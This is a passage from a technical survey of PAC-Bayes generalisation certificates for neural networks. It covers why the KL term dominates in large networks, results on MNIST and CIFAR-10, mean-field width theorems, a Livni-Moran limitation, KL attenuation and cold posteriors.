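In the last row, each training label was set by a coin flip. The network has the same architecture as the one in the first row, but its KL term is 39 times as large and its certificate is vacuous. The certificate should be vacuous, because coin flips can't be predicted. The bound therefore depends on what the network learned, not just on its size.

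The random-label run also shows how much larger the KL term is than it needs to be. Every classifier has a true error of 50% on random labels, and the trained one had a training error of 11.2%. The binary kl between those two rates is 0.34, so by the PAC-Bayes theorem any posterior that fits the labels this well must, with high probability, have a KL term of at least about 18,800 nats. The trained Gaussian's KL term was more than ten times this minimum. Dziugaite and Roy note that the ideal result would have been a training error near 50% and a KL term near zero, which would have given a certificate only slightly above 50%. Gradient descent did not reach this result in 500,000 steps.

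The KL term is larger than necessary partly because many settings of the weights give the same network. Reordering the 600 units of a hidden layer changes the weights but not the predictions. A posterior spread evenly over all these equivalent settings would have a smaller KL term, provided the prior also gives them equal density. Dziugaite and Roy show that the reduction is at most the logarithm of the number of settings, which for 600 units is ln(600!), or about 3,240 nats. That would be a large reduction in a KL term of 5,144, but they found no practical way to calculate the KL term of such a posterior. They therefore centred the prior on the random initial weights, which already fix one ordering of the units. If training keeps that ordering, the trained weights should be closer to their starting point than to zero. The certificates were much better than with a prior centred on zero.

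### Ten-class MNIST

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues ran the harder test, classifying all ten digits with 60,000 training images. Random guessing would give an error of 90%. They started the posterior at the random initial weights instead of at a trained network. The fully connected network has two hidden layers of 600 units, the same as one of the networks in the 2017 table. The convolutional network has two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. For each loss, they tried different prior spreads, learning rates and momentum values and kept the run with the best certificate on the error rate.

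| Network | Training loss | Certificate | KL/n | Test error, stochastic | Test error, mean weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Quadratic | 31.6% | 0.138 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| Fully connected | λ | 32.8% | 0.186 | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Fully connected | Classic | 33.0% | 0.081 | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| Convolutional | Quadratic | 21.7% | 0.104 | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| Convolutional | λ | 22.0% | 0.126 | 4.0% | 2.1% |
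| Convolutional | Classic | 22.8% | 0.062 | 8.7% | 4.3% |

Ordinary training of the same networks gives test errors of 1.5% and 0.9%. The stochastic predictor with the best certificate therefore makes about six times as many mistakes as an ordinary network, and its certificate is three to four times its own error. The counting method from the first section, applied to the 10,000 MNIST test images, gives a certificate of under 1.8% for the ordinary fully connected network.

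The three losses give nearly the same certificate for each network. For the fully connected network, the certificates differ by 1.5 points, while the stochastic test error ranges from 7.3% to 14.1%. Training with the λ loss gives a larger KL term and fewer errors than training with the classic loss. Near the best value of the bound, changes in the error and KL terms almost cancel, so switching from the quadratic to the λ loss could improve accuracy and worsen the certificate by about one point. The shape of the prior matters somewhat more in this setting. With Laplace distributions in place of Gaussians, the quadratic loss gives the convolutional network a certificate of 24.3% instead of 21.7%.

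The convolutional network does better on every measure. Its training error is lower, and its KL term is about 6,200 nats, compared with 8,300 for the fully connected network. The KL term is smaller because an architecture that suits images needs to learn less from the data.

### A rerun with a different result

In 2025, García-Pérez and colleagues used the same fully connected architecture, confidence level and number of weight samples (150,000). Their 32.5% certificate is slightly looser than the 31.6% from 2021. It looks like an improvement in their paper because the baseline there is a rerun of the quadratic loss, which gives 42.5%.

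The eleven-point difference between two runs of the same loss probably comes from how each team chose its settings. The quadratic loss bounds the rescaled cross-entropy, not the error rate. On the cross-entropy, the 2025 rerun has the better certificate, 0.171 compared with 0.203 in 2021. It achieves this by staying close to the prior, with a KL/n of 0.033 instead of 0.138 and a training error of 30% instead of 9.5%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues picked the run with the best certificate on the error rate, which can favour settings that move the network further from the prior than minimising the loss alone would. The rerun looks like what the quadratic loss gives when the settings are not chosen for the error rate. The runs also differ in smaller ways, such as the range of prior spreads.

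The 2025 improvement, which corrects the loss for the error rate, saves a search over settings and helps a lot within one set-up. But when García-Pérez and colleagues also tuned how heavily the KL term counts during training, all three of their losses gave certificates of 31.5%, almost the same as the 2021 figure. Since two teams reached this limit with several different losses, the results suggest that it comes from the independent Gaussian weights and the random centre of the prior rather than from the training loss, although no one has proved that.

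### CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, García-Pérez and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on 50,000 images, using the versions of their losses that target the error rate. The table gives the average certificate over ten random seeds.

| Layers | Weights | Quadratic | r + K + √(2rK) | Inverted binary kl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9,946 | 84.1% | 74.5% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 315,722 | 82.3% | 77.3% | 75.8% |
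| 5 | 12,266 | over 90% | over 90% | 75.6% |

Random guessing gives 90% error, so certificates of 74% to 76% are not vacuous, but they are too weak to show that a classifier is useful. With ordinary training, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' 15-layer network reached a test error of about 14%. The certificates are high mostly because the certified network itself is inaccurate, and less because of the margin the bound adds. The training error that enters the inverted binary kl is already between 58% and 60%, because fitting the data further would raise the bound more through the KL term than it would lower it through the training error.

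The choice of loss matters much more here than on MNIST. With two of the three losses, the five-layer network ends training with a KL term of zero. The posterior is then identical to the prior, so the network has learned nothing and its certificate is just above the error rate of random weights. The network has only 12,266 weights, so one extra layer was enough to cause this collapse. García-Pérez and colleagues report that larger networks collapse in the same way. They also report that networks with nine or more layers, the kind that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, give vacuous certificates unless the prior uses data.

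Non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10 existed before García-Pérez and colleagues (2025), who describe theirs as the first. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) certified an error of about 17% with priors trained on part of the data. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) reached 58.2% without using any data in the prior. At most, the 2025 paper has the first non-vacuous bound with a data-free prior for Gaussian weights trained directly on the bound. When Lotfi and colleagues ran the 2021 method on CIFAR-10 with a data-free prior, they got 89.9%, which is no better than guessing.

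Their own method instead trains a network that can be described in very few bits, and uses a prior that gives more probability to networks with shorter descriptions. The KL term is then roughly the length of the compressed file, converted from bits to nats. Because the compressed weights can take only a finite number of values, the certificate covers that one network rather than a stochastic predictor. On MNIST, a file of 0.38 kilobytes, or about 2,100 nats, gives a certificate of 11.6%, roughly half the 21.7% for the convolutional network with Gaussian weights. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the certificate is 32.8%, compared with a little under 50% for the 2021 method. The compression certificates also weaken quickly as the task gets harder, reaching 94.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

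### Data-free results from 2026

A certificate can be useless even when it covers few weights. *Information on trajectories* (2026) computes a PAC-Bayes certificate for the 650 last-layer weights of a trained 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, with all other layers frozen. With a prior centred on zero, the bound on the error rate is 41.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1 and the actual one is 0.078. With the prior centred on the trained weights and everything else unchanged, the bound is 0.153. The prior's spread was only 0.01 in both cases, so any distance from its centre adds heavily to the KL term, and a wider prior around zero might have given a better bound. The weights here also came from ordinary training, whereas the networks above traded accuracy for a smaller KL term.

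*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, October 2026) reports data-free certificates on ten-class MNIST of 16.1% for a linear classifier with 7,850 weights and between 8.8% and 10.3% for five larger networks, the largest with 4.2 million weights. If these certificates held, they would be the tightest in this section and would show no loosening with network size.

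The method puts the prior on data distributions instead of weights. A fixed training procedure turns each data distribution into a weight vector, so a prior and posterior over data distributions also define a prior and posterior over weights. Applying the same function to two distributions can never increase the KL divergence between them. The method therefore correctly bounds the KL term over weights by the KL divergence over data distributions, which doesn't depend on the number of weights.

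The problem is that Vashishtha calculates the divergence over data distributions using only the number of training examples in each of 256 cells of the input space. Dividing the space into cells is also a function applied to both distributions, so by the same rule it can only make the divergence smaller. A certificate needs an upper bound on the KL term. The full divergence would supply one, but the paper uses a lower bound on that divergence. The full divergence is infinite for a smooth base distribution like the uniform one in these experiments, because the posterior gives positive probability to the exact training examples and the prior gives them none.

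Random labels illustrate the error. The cells in the experiments depend only on the images, so replacing every label with a random one would leave the penalty unchanged. A network with 4.2 million weights can memorise 60,000 random labels, as the much smaller network in Dziugaite and Roy's experiment nearly did with 55,000. Its training error would then be close to zero, and the formula would certify a true error of at most about 9%, when the true error would be 90%.

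## Why does the KL term dominate as networks grow?

Rivasplata and colleagues found that the KL term was the biggest problem in training on a PAC-Bayes bound, especially in larger networks, and that most of the training effort went into reducing it. The size of the KL term depends on how far the posterior's means are from the prior's, and on how many weights need a narrower spread than the prior gives them. Under a factorised distribution, the KL term is a sum with one entry per weight, but measured KL terms grow much more slowly than the number of weights, and in some experiments they hardly grow at all.

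### How many nats can each weight use?

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a fully connected network with about 838,000 weights on the 60,000 MNIST examples. With a data-free prior, the network's KL term was about 8,300 nats, or 0.01 nats per weight.

By the Gaussian formula, a hundredth of a nat per weight allows the mean to shift by 0.14 prior standard deviations or the spread to shrink by 10%, but not both. Halving the spread takes 0.32 nats. If every weight in this network needed half the prior's spread, the KL term would be about 266,000 nats and KL/n would be 4.4. The certificate would then be 98.8% even if the network made no training mistakes, and for ten classes any certificate above 90% is vacuous.

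With no training mistakes, the certificate reaches 90% when KL/n is about 2.3. The KL term of a network with p weights can therefore average at most 2.3n/p nats per weight before the guarantee becomes vacuous. This limit is 0.165 nats per weight for the MNIST network and 0.014 for a network with ten million weights trained on the same data.

These figures are averages, and the nats can be divided unevenly among the weights. Suppose 99% of the weights in the MNIST network kept their prior distribution. The other 1% could then use one nat each, which is enough to shift a weight's mean by 1.4 prior standard deviations or to cut its standard deviation to less than a quarter of the prior's. A large network can have a good certificate if most of the change from the prior is in a small share of its weights, or if each weight changes only very slightly.

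The same arithmetic casts doubt on an early result. In 2019, Rivasplata and colleagues reported a certificate of 2.3% and a test error of 1.4% on MNIST, for a network with three hidden layers of 600 units and a prior centred on random weights. Even with no training mistakes, that certificate requires a KL term below about 1,150 nats, or less than 0.001 nats for each of the network's 1.2 million weights. It is safer to rely on the later experiments with Pérez-Ortiz, which involved two of the same researchers and found a KL term seven times as large with the same loss in a smaller network.

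### Why precise weights are expensive

The stochastic predictor adds noise to every weight, and some weights can tolerate less noise than others. A simple model shows what the best spread is. Suppose that noise of variance σ² in one weight adds ½hσ² to the training error, where h measures how sharply the error curves as that weight changes. Let c be the reduction in training error that justifies one extra nat of KL. The spread that minimises the total cost then satisfies

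1/σ² = 1/σ₀² + h/c

If h is much smaller than c/σ₀², the weight can keep the prior's spread σ₀ with almost no penalty. If h is much larger, the spread must shrink, which adds roughly ½ ln(hσ₀²/c) − ½ nats to the KL term. In the worked example of the second section, one nat was equivalent to about 1.1 training mistakes, so c was about 1.1/n. More data makes c smaller, so more weights need a narrower spread and each of them adds more to the KL term, though this amount grows only logarithmically.

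Noise in a single weight rarely matters, but the effects add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that noise at the prior's spread causes an average of 0.01 training mistakes per weight. Over 838,000 weights that is 8,380 mistakes, or 14% of the training set. If one nat counts as much as one mistake, the formula shrinks each spread by only about 1%, which removes about 2% of these mistakes. Removing half of them would add almost 0.1 nats per weight to the KL term, or 81,000 nats in total, and would push the certificate above 80%. The network with the best certificate therefore stays noisy and makes many mistakes. This is probably much of the reason the stochastic MNIST network had a training error of 9.5%, while ordinary training of the same network brought it down to 0.07%.

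### Why training can end where it started

Shifting the means involves a similar trade-off. Moving them a distance d from the prior's means adds d²/(2σ₀²) nats to the KL term. If the training error falls at a rate g along the way and the KL term has weight c, the best distance is σ₀²g/c, which gives a KL term of σ₀²g²/(2c²). If c is large or g is small, the best posterior is therefore almost the same as the prior.

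Both problems are worst at the start of training. All the bounds contain a term like √K, which rises most steeply near zero, so the first nats raise the bound the most. For a ten-class problem with 50,000 examples, a network that is still guessing (90% error) and a KL term of zero, differentiating the formulas gives the number of training mistakes that one extra nat must remove to be worthwhile. It is about 48 for both the quadratic loss and r + K + √(2rK), and about 15 for the inverted binary kl. With the same gradient, the first two losses would lead to a KL term about ten times smaller. This may be why the five-layer CIFAR-10 network in the previous section collapsed to its prior under those two losses but not under the inverted kl. Once the KL term reaches 500 nats, the quadratic loss requires removing only about 7 mistakes per nat, so a network that gets past the start can learn more.

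The rate g is often small in large networks because the gradient is an average over noisy networks. With σ₀ = 0.03, the noise in a first-layer weight of the MNIST network is about as large as the initial weight. When such noise passes through more layers, the output depends less on the input, and a small shift in the mean of any one weight reduces the error less.

### Differences that don't change the network

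Part of the KL term can come from differences that do not affect predictions. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying all its incoming weights by 1.1 and dividing all its outgoing weights by 1.1 does not change its contribution to the next layer. Rescaling the means and spreads of a posterior in this way leaves the stochastic predictor unchanged.

The KL term does change. Start from a posterior equal to the prior, with σ₀ = 0.03, and rescale one unit in the first hidden layer of the MNIST network in this way. It has 785 incoming weights, counting its bias, and 600 outgoing ones. The KL term rises from zero to about 20 nats. Rescaling all 600 units in the layer raises it to about 12,000 nats, more than the whole KL term of the trained network, although the predictor hasn't changed at all. (There are newer bounds that are designed not to change under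 such rescaling.)

Training on the bound would avoid this unnecessary increase in the KL term, because gradient descent would reduce the term by undoing the rescaling. But a factorised posterior still can't spread over all the equivalent versions of a network. Rescaled versions are equivalent only if the incoming weights grow as the outgoing ones shrink, and independent weights can't vary together like that. For the same reason, the posterior can't cover the reorderings of hidden units described in the previous section. It has to concentrate near one version, which adds to the KL term.

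### Wide Bayesian networks that ignore the data

The most precise result on this problem comes from Bayesian neural networks. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, studied mean-field variational inference, a standard way of approximating a Bayesian posterior with a factorised Gaussian. It chooses the Q that maximises

average log-likelihood of the data under Q − KL(Q||P)

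Dividing by −n turns this into an average loss plus KL/n, which has the same form as the λ loss with a fixed λ.

The theorem concerns fully connected networks of any depth with M units in each hidden layer. Every weight has a standard Gaussian prior, and the network divides the input to each layer after the first by √M to keep its size stable. The activation function must be odd, meaning φ(−z) = −φ(z), and must not change too quickly. Tanh networks and linear networks both qualify. The data set is fixed, and the model of the data is a Gaussian with constant noise. As M goes to infinity, the distribution of the network's outputs under any optimal factorised posterior converges to their distribution under the prior, so the network learns nothing from the data.

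The proof is easiest to follow for one hidden layer:

1. The weights are independent under Q, so the mean output is 1/√M times the product of the mean output weights and the mean activations of the hidden units.
2. If the incoming weights have mean zero, positive and negative activations cancel, because φ is odd. The mean activations can therefore be no larger than the shift in the means of the incoming weights, apart from a factor that depends on the input.
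3. The KL term is at least half the squared length of the vector of means. For an input x with D features, this gives |mean output| ≤ (2/√M)(1 + ‖x‖/√D) · KL(Q||P).
4. The optimal Q is at least as good as the prior, so its KL term can't exceed the improvement it brings in log-likelihood. That improvement has an upper limit that depends on the data but not on M. The mean output therefore shrinks to zero at least as fast as 1/√M.
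5. A similar argument shows that the variance of the output approaches its value under the prior. With Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood depends only on the mean and variance of the output, so the improvement over the prior goes to zero, and the KL term goes to zero with it.

For an input with ‖x‖ = √D, step 3 implies that a mean output of 1 requires a KL term of at least √M/4. This minimum is about 6 nats for M = 600 units and 250 nats for a million. With only a few data points, a KL term of 250 nats raises the bound by more than fitting the data lowers it.

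The exact Bayesian posterior doesn't have this problem. As the network gets wider, that posterior approaches the posterior of a Gaussian process, which fits the data. The prior is the same in both cases, so the failure comes from restricting Q to independent weights. Coker and colleagues confirmed the effect on two data points with values −1 and +1. In networks with more than about 1,000 units, the mean prediction stayed within about 0.01 of the prior's mean of zero. With tanh networks on two real data sets, test error rose as the networks got wider. They also connect the result to "over-pruning", which Trippe and Turner discussed in 2017. In over-pruning, the posterior fixes many output weights near zero, so the hidden units behind them have no effect and their incoming weights can return to the prior without worsening the fit.

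The theorem doesn't directly cover the networks in the previous section. Its constants are too loose for networks of ordinary width. The guarantee also requires the width M to be much larger than N^(L+1), where N is the number of examples and L the number of hidden layers. For 60,000 examples and two hidden layers, that means more than 2 × 10¹⁴ units per layer. For classification, Coker and colleagues proved that the mean and variance of the output converge to the prior's, but convergence of the whole distribution is still a conjecture.

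The assumption of an odd activation function is also necessary. Coker and colleagues constructed a data set on which a wide ReLU network does learn something. A ReLU unit's average activation under the prior isn't zero, and it depends on the input. Shifting the mean of every output weight by 1/√M adds up these averages to produce a useful output, and it adds a total of half a nat to the KL term for any M. But such shifts can produce only a very limited set of functions. On all the data sets Coker and colleagues tested, wider ReLU networks fitted the data worse, though it isn't clear that they were converging to the prior.

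### Wide networks with a prior at the starting weights

The result also depends on the prior being centred on zero. Most PAC-Bayes experiments instead centre it on the random initial weights. Each hidden unit then has its own non-zero average activation, which the output weights can use as a feature, so the cancellation in step 2 no longer happens.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Demystify Optimization and Generalization of Over-parameterized PAC-Bayesian Learning*, analysed very wide networks with such a prior. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed output weights. They train the means and spreads of the incoming weights on a squared error plus λ·KL/n. In very wide networks, each weight moves so little that the output is nearly a linear function of the weights. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) then describes the whole training process. It measures how much a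 training step on the input x′ changes the output for x. At the end of training, the mean prediction for a new input x is approximately

Θ(x, X) (Θ(X, X) + (λ/σ₀²) I)⁻¹ Y

where X is the set of training inputs, Y the labels and I the identity matrix. This is kernel ridge regression, a standard method that fits the training labels while penalising complicated functions. The KL term provides the penalty, whose strength is λ/σ₀². Without the KL term, the network would fit every training label exactly. With it, a pattern in the labels for which the kernel has eigenvalue e is learned only up to the fraction e/(e + λ/σ₀²). A narrow prior therefore makes the network learn less, and if λ/σ₀² is much larger than all the eigenvalues, the network stays close to its starting point.

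The width doesn't appear in this formula, and it doesn't affect the distance that the means move, which depends only on the kernel, the labels and the penalty. This agrees with an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained networks of different widths m, each with three hidden layers, on 128 MNIST images. The change in the weights, relative to their initial size, fell as 1/√m in the input and output layers and as 1/m in the hidden layers. The initial size of these layers grows as √m and m respectively, so the absolute distance stayed about the same. A wider network then has the same KL term, spread over more weights.

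The analysis treats the spreads as fixed, and one of its theorems, for training without the KL term, requires a width proportional to at least n⁶, which is about 5 × 10²⁸ for 60,000 examples. So neither this analysis nor the theorem of Coker and colleagues describes real networks exactly, but together they suggest that the centre of the prior matters more than the number of weights.

### Does the KL term grow with the number of weights?

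Researchers disagree about whether the KL term grows with network size. García-Pérez and colleagues say the main issue with the PAC-Bayes framework is that the KL term scales with the number of weights, the "extrinsic" dimension of the weight space. The "intrinsic" dimension, which describes the complexity of the learned solution, is much lower, and they argue that the gap widens as networks get deeper. In contrast, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* that the KL term does not increase with the number of parameters. They trained the prior on half of the data and evaluated the bound on the other half.

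The table compares three experiments in which the researchers changed the size of the network and kept the rest of the set-up similar.

| Experiment | Centre of the prior | Number of weights | KL term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, two-class MNIST, two hidden layers | Random initial weights | 326,000 → 2,384,000 | 5,791 → 8,558 |
| García-Pérez and colleagues, CIFAR-10, four layers | Random initial weights | 9,946 → 315,722 | 2,550 → 3,850 |
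| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, ten-class MNIST | Weights trained on half of the data | 8,000 → 1,200,000 | 6 → 6 |

In García-Pérez and colleagues' first two experiments, the KL term grew by a factor of 1.5 while the number of weights grew by factors of 7 and 32. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the KL term per weight fell from 0.26 to 0.012 nats. These results don't support the claim that the KL term is proportional to the number of weights. However, the comparison includes only the networks that learned. In their larger networks, the KL penalty prevented learning, and the networks collapsed to the prior with a KL term of zero.

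With trained priors, KL/n grows less with network size, though it is slightly too strong to say that it does not increase. Between the smallest and largest networks, it rose about 300-fold on Mammography, a medical data set, and about sixfold on Spambase. These are increases from almost nothing to about one nat or less, which makes no practical difference to a certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the flat trend. Large networks may behave differently during optimisation, so that their weights need smaller updates, or their trained priors may already be so good that the posterior doesn't need to move far. Either would also explain an earlier finding on CIFAR-10, again with trained priors, that the KL term fell as networks got deeper.

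When the MNIST network with 838,000 weights was given a prior trained on half the data with the same loss, its KL/n on the remaining 30,000 examples was 0.001, or about 30 nats instead of 8,300. The KL term shrank by a factor of more than 250 with the same number of weights, because the posterior had less left to learn.

The KL term grows with the number of weights when many of them need a narrower spread than the prior's, because each such weight adds to it. Whether this happens depends partly on how the learner sets σ₀, the prior's standard deviation. If a unit receives 600 inputs through weights with the usual random initialisation, noise with σ₀ = 0.03 adds about 70% as much variance to its total input as the initial weights do. With 2,400 inputs and the same σ₀, the noise adds about 2.8 times as much variance as the weights and drowns out the signal. Halving σ₀ restores the original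 ratio. If σ₀ stays the same, the posterior has to halve the spread of every weight for the network to learn, which adds 0.32 nats per weight.

A smaller σ₀ also increases the penalty for shifting the means, because the KL term measures distances in units of σ₀. Halving σ₀ quadruples the penalty for a given shift. In wide networks this doesn't necessarily raise the KL term, because each weight also needs to move less. Depth may have a different effect, because noise from one layer passes through all the later ones. Dziugaite and Roy's KL terms rose more with depth than with width.

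García-Pérez and colleagues also found that the starting point makes little difference to the certificate. Across ten random seeds, the error of the MNIST prior varied by about 4 points around its average, but the certificate varied by less than 1 point. They conclude that good solutions are spread fairly evenly through the weight space, so one lies near any random starting point, and that the KL penalty confines the search to a very small region around that point. If so, the posterior doesn't need to move far, but the nearest solutions that fit within the penalty are still mediocre.

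### A learning problem that no prior can certify

Livni and Moran (2020) proved in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* that even a good prior does not always give a useful certificate. Their example is one of the simplest learning problems. Each input is a whole number, and its label is + if the number lies above an unknown threshold and − otherwise. Any algorithm that picks a threshold consistent with the examples needs fewer than 50 of them to get an error below 25% with 99% confidence, however large the numbers are.

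Livni and Moran show that for any learning algorithm, any sample size and any number B, however large, there is a data distribution that is hard for PAC-Bayes bounds, even though some threshold gets every label right. With probability at least 1/16 over the draw of the examples, either the KL term exceeds B or the predictor's error exceeds 25%. This holds for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution.

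An algorithm that places its threshold at one of the examples illustrates the difficulty. If the inputs are spread evenly over a huge range of numbers, the threshold could end up almost anywhere in that range. No prior can give all those positions a high probability, so the KL term is usually large and grows with the logarithm of the range. The KL term would be small if the algorithm instead had to pick from a few well-spaced thresholds chosen in advance, with a uniform prior over them. But the algorithm would then fail on a distribution whose inputs all fall between two of those thresholds.

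For this reason, no single distribution is hard for every algorithm, and Livni and Moran had to construct a different one for each. They used Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large structure. It guarantees that any large enough range of numbers contains a large subset on which the algorithm's predictions depend almost entirely on the labels and order of the examples, not their actual values. The hard distribution is uniform over this subset, with the true threshold in the middle. A good predictor must switch from − to + somewhere, and since the algorithm responds almost only to order, the position of the switch moves with the examples. A lemma then shows that no prior can be close to the posteriors for most of these positions.

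This matters only when the range of numbers is enormous. The theorem shows only that the sample size needed for a useful PAC-Bayes bound grows at least as fast as log*(N), where N is the size of the range and log*(N) is the number of times one must take the logarithm of N to reach 1. In base 2, it is only 5 for N = 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Livni and Moran call this mild dependence perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. On a computer that stores inputs as 32-bit numbers, a uniform prior over every possible threshold would give a KL term of at most about 22 nats, which is negligible with 60,000 examples.

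So the result does little to explain why certificates for real networks are loose. Their KL terms run to thousands of nats on ordinary images, whose distribution wasn't built to defeat the training algorithm. Non-vacuous certificates on MNIST show that the obstacle can be overcome there. The theorem does rule out the inference that a network with no useful PAC-Bayes certificate must generalise badly. Livni and Moran give the example of the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. It learns thresholds quickly, while any algorithm that always has a useful PAC-Bayes bound must fail on some of the same distributions.

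The limit also applies only to the standard form of the bound. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) treats the limit Livni and Moran found as one of two deficiencies of standard PAC-Bayes bounds, and develops alternatives that can handle any class of predictors with a finite VC dimension, including thresholds.

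## Does it help to give the KL term less weight during training?

The KL term keeps large networks close to their prior, so many researchers multiply it by a factor η below 1 in the training loss, a technique called KL attenuation. This usually makes the network more accurate but its certificate worse, because the certificate still includes the full KL term. The factor improves the certificate only when the KL term had the wrong weight in the original training loss.

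### Bayes by Backprop

Papers on PAC-Bayes training usually trace the factor to Bayes by Backprop, the method that Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. It is a form of the mean-field variational inference described in the previous section, so its loss is the average cross-entropy plus KL/n. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues write the loss in a more general form:

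f_bbb = r(Q) + η · KL(Q||P)/n

With η = 1, this is the Bayesian loss. The 2015 paper instead split the KL term unevenly among the batches of each pass through the data, giving half to the first batch, a quarter to the second and so on. The shares add up to 1, so the KL term keeps its full weight overall, but less than a thousandth of it remains after the first ten batches.

The effect of a given η depends on the scale of the loss. The Bayesian loss uses the ordinary cross-entropy, while the PAC-Bayes losses divide it by 11.5 to keep it between 0 and 1. Dividing the whole Bayesian loss by 11.5 gives its KL term a weight of about 0.087, so ordinary Bayesian training already gives the KL term a small weight on the PAC-Bayes scale.

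### Which factors do the bounds justify?

The certificate is valid for any η, because the factor only affects which posterior training finds, and the learner then puts the full KL term into the theorem. The attenuated loss, however, may no longer be an upper bound on the risk. The λ loss can be rearranged as

f_λ = [ r(Q) + (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(nλ) ] / (1 − λ/2)

For a fixed λ, the logarithm and the denominator don't depend on Q, so minimising f_λ over Q is the same as minimising r(Q) + KL/(nλ). This is the Bayes by Backprop loss with a KL weight of η = 1/λ. The bound requires λ to be below 2, so it doesn't hold for η of 1/2 or less. The best λ is never above 1, so the tightest version of the bound has η of at least 1.

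Alquier's simpler bound, from the first section, allows any factor that the learner fixes in advance, but a small factor adds a large constant:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + η · (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/n + 1/(8η)

With η = 0.1 the last term is 1.25, so the bound is vacuous even for a network that makes no mistakes.

### What attenuation does to the certificate

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested attenuating the KL term on ten-class MNIST, using their convolutional network and data-free priors. The attenuation factor is 0.001 in their results table but 0.0001 in their text. The rows marked "full" are for repeat runs without attenuation, except for Bayes by Backprop, which used a factor in both of its rows (0.1 in the first).

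| Training loss | Weight of the KL term | Certificate | KL/n | Test error, stochastic | Test error, mean weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Full | 21.7% | 0.104 | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| Quadratic | Attenuated | 28.2% | 0.217 | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| λ | Full | 22.0% | 0.126 | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| λ | Attenuated | 32.4% | 0.300 | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Classic | Full | 22.8% | 0.062 | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Classic | Attenuated | 28.5% | 0.217 | 3.4% | 2.1% |
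| Bayes by Backprop | 0.1 | 36.5% | 0.395 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Bayes by Backprop | Attenuated | 49.7% | 0.640 | 1.1% | 0.8% |

Each reduction in the weight lowers the test error but raises the certificate. The most accurate network, in the last row, has about the same test error as one from ordinary training (0.9%), but its certificate only guarantees an error below 50%.

For the quadratic loss, giving the KL term less weight increased it by about 6,800 nats and removed about 1,230 training mistakes, or 0.18 mistakes per nat. By the gradient of the exact theorem, lowering the certificate required each extra nat to remove about 0.6 mistakes at the original posterior and about 0.4 at the one trained with less weight on the KL term. The gain in training accuracy was therefore too small to offset the larger KL term.

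A factor of 0.001 only doubled the KL term, probably because Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues still chose the other settings by the certificate, which favours settings that keep the posterior near the prior. They also used the certificate to choose the factor for the main Bayes by Backprop runs, from values between 0.00001 and 0.1. The best certificate always came from 0.1, which reduces the KL term's weight least, although some of the rejected runs had lower test errors.

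Attenuation helps even less when the prior is already good. With a prior trained on half of the data, it lowered the test error for the quadratic loss only from 1.04% to 1.01%, while the certificate rose from 1.6% to 3.0%.

### Cold posteriors

A closely related effect in Bayesian deep learning is called the cold posterior effect. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) gave the posterior a temperature T by raising both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T. T = 1 gives the standard Bayes posterior, and lower temperatures concentrate it around the best-fitting weights. They averaged predictions over samples from the posterior of a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. At T = 1 these predictions were worse than those of an ordinary trained network. They were much better below T = 0.1, and still beat the ordinary network at T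 = 0.0001. For a network that classified film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Wenzel and colleagues also listed KL weights from 1/2 down to 0.00001 in earlier papers that trained an approximate posterior, as Bayes by Backprop does. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

Attenuation and cooling are almost the same operation. If Q can be any distribution, the attenuated Bayesian loss has its minimum at a posterior proportional to the prior times the likelihood to the power 1/η. This is Bayes' rule applied to 1/η copies of every example, so with η = 0.001 the 60,000 MNIST images count as 60 million. This posterior is usually called "tempered" because only the likelihood is raised to a power. A cold posterior also sharpens the prior, multiplying a Gaussian prior's variance by T. The copies don't count in the certificate,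 which divides the KL term by the real number of examples.

If the model and the prior were right and the inference exact, T = 1 should be the best choice, so Wenzel and colleagues' result led researchers to look for what was wrong. Some explanations point to the likelihood, the prior or the way training images are augmented. Zhang (2024) argues in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* that a wrong model produces the effect only when the Bayesian posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data less well than it could. Networks that the KL term holds near their prior also underfit.

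In *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025) trained a 50-layer network with over a million weights on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a Gaussian posterior with one spread for all weights. With the Bayesian loss, the network underfit severely. The KL term shrank towards zero during training, and the test accuracy was 28.6%. Multiplying the likelihood term by the number of weights divided by the number of examples, which is equivalent to multiplying the KL term by less than 0.001, raised the accuracy to 87.3%.

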